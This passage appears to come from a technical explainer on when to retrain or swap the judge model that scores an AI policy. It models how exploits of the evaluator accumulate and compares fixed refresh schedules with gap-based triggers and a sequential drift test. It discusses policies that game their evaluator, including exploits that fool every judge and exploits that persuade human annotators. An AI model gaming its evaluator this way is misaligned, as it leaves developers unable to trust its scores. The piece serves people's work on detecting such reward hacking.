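| Share of loss that carries over | Best interval, in periods | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 9 |

The exact interval matters fairly little. With no carry-over, refreshing every four or every nine periods gives an average loss of 3.25, only 8% above the minimum. Reducing the start-up cost, S, helps more. If anchors and an overlap period cut S from 9 to 2.25, the best interval falls to three periods and the minimum loss halves to 1.5.

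The model's most important assumption is that every refresh removes the same share of the remaining exploits, so an exploit that survives one refresh may disappear at the next. This is why, in the model, it is better to refresh more often when more exploits carry over. The assumption is plausible if people label the surviving exploits and the developer retrains on those labels.

A developer who only swaps between judges with the same blind spots should refresh less often. Suppose half of the new loss in each period comes from exploits that fool every available judge. Refreshing can then reduce only the other half, which grows by 0.25 per period, so the best interval lengthens to √(2 × 9 ÷ 0.25), or about 8.5 periods. The half that refreshing can't reduce also grows by 0.25 per period, however often the developer refreshes. Zhou's results suggest that some errors do persist when the judge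 changes, at least among the judges tested.

The model also assumes that loss grows at a steady rate and that q does not depend on T. In practice, a policy often improves before it starts to overoptimise, and its decline can then accelerate. Wolf and colleagues also found that badly overoptimised policies were hard to recover, so waiting too long can raise q. Both are reasons to refresh somewhat earlier than the formula gives. However, the benefits of retraining in their experiment flattened after about three rounds, so later intervals could be longer.

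### A fixed schedule or a trigger

A refresh schedule is easy to plan, but a developer has to set it without knowing how fast exploits will spread, and that speed varied widely between judges in Wang's experiments. The developer can instead refresh when the gap between the evaluator's scores and human labels becomes too wide.

The original anchor cases can't show whether the policy is exploiting the evaluator. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that if the outputs and their human labels are fixed, only a change in the evaluator can alter the gap between its scores and the labels. Suppose an unchanged evaluator gives the anchors an average of 7.0 and people give them 6.8. The gap will stay at 0.2 however badly the policy exploits the evaluator. If the evaluator gives a sample of the policy's newest answers 9.0 and people give them 6.0, the gap on that sample is 3.0. Triggering a refresh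 when exploitation appears therefore requires people to label new answers in every period.

The fixed anchors still help tell two problems apart. If the gap widens only on new outputs, the policy is probably exploiting the evaluator. If the gap also changes on the anchors, the evaluator has changed, perhaps because the company that hosts it updated the model without notice.

A trigger can also go off by chance. Li tested the common practice of checking the recent gap after every new observation and raising an alarm at the usual 5% significance level. This produced false alarms in 75% of simulated runs on one dataset and 67% on another, because the small chance of error at each check adds up over hundreds of checks.

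Li's alternative treats the evidence as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, at each anchor, bets that the gap has moved. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units. With five scoring criteria and two directions of change for each, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. In the simulations it was about 3%.

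The method needs enough data to be this reliable. With 200 anchors, it detected a real change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on the first dataset, typically after about 500 further outputs. With 50 anchors, checked a quarter as often, it detected the change in only four runs. Li studied changes in the judge and did not test whether the method would detect a policy's exploits on freshly labelled outputs.

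The choice of trigger also matters. In the invented model with no carry-over, a developer who expects the loss to grow by 0.5 per period might refresh every six periods or whenever the loss reaches 3. If the developer is right, both rules lead to a refresh at the same time. The table shows the average loss if the developer is wrong.

| Actual growth in loss per period | Refresh every six periods | Refresh when the loss reaches 3 | Refresh when the total loss since the last refresh reaches 9 |
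|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

A trigger based on the size of the gap does no better than the schedule. When exploits spread quickly, the schedule refreshes too rarely and the trigger too often, and the two mistakes cause equal losses. Under the rule in the last column, a refresh happens when the total loss since the last one equals the cost of refreshing, S. That total is aT²/2, so it reaches S when T = √(2S/a), which is the best interval for any rate of growth.

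These figures assume that the developer can measure the loss exactly and for free. Labelling costs and delays favour a schedule, while uncertainty about how fast exploits spread favours a trigger. A developer who uses a trigger should still set a maximum interval, because an exploit that also persuades the annotators will never widen the gap.
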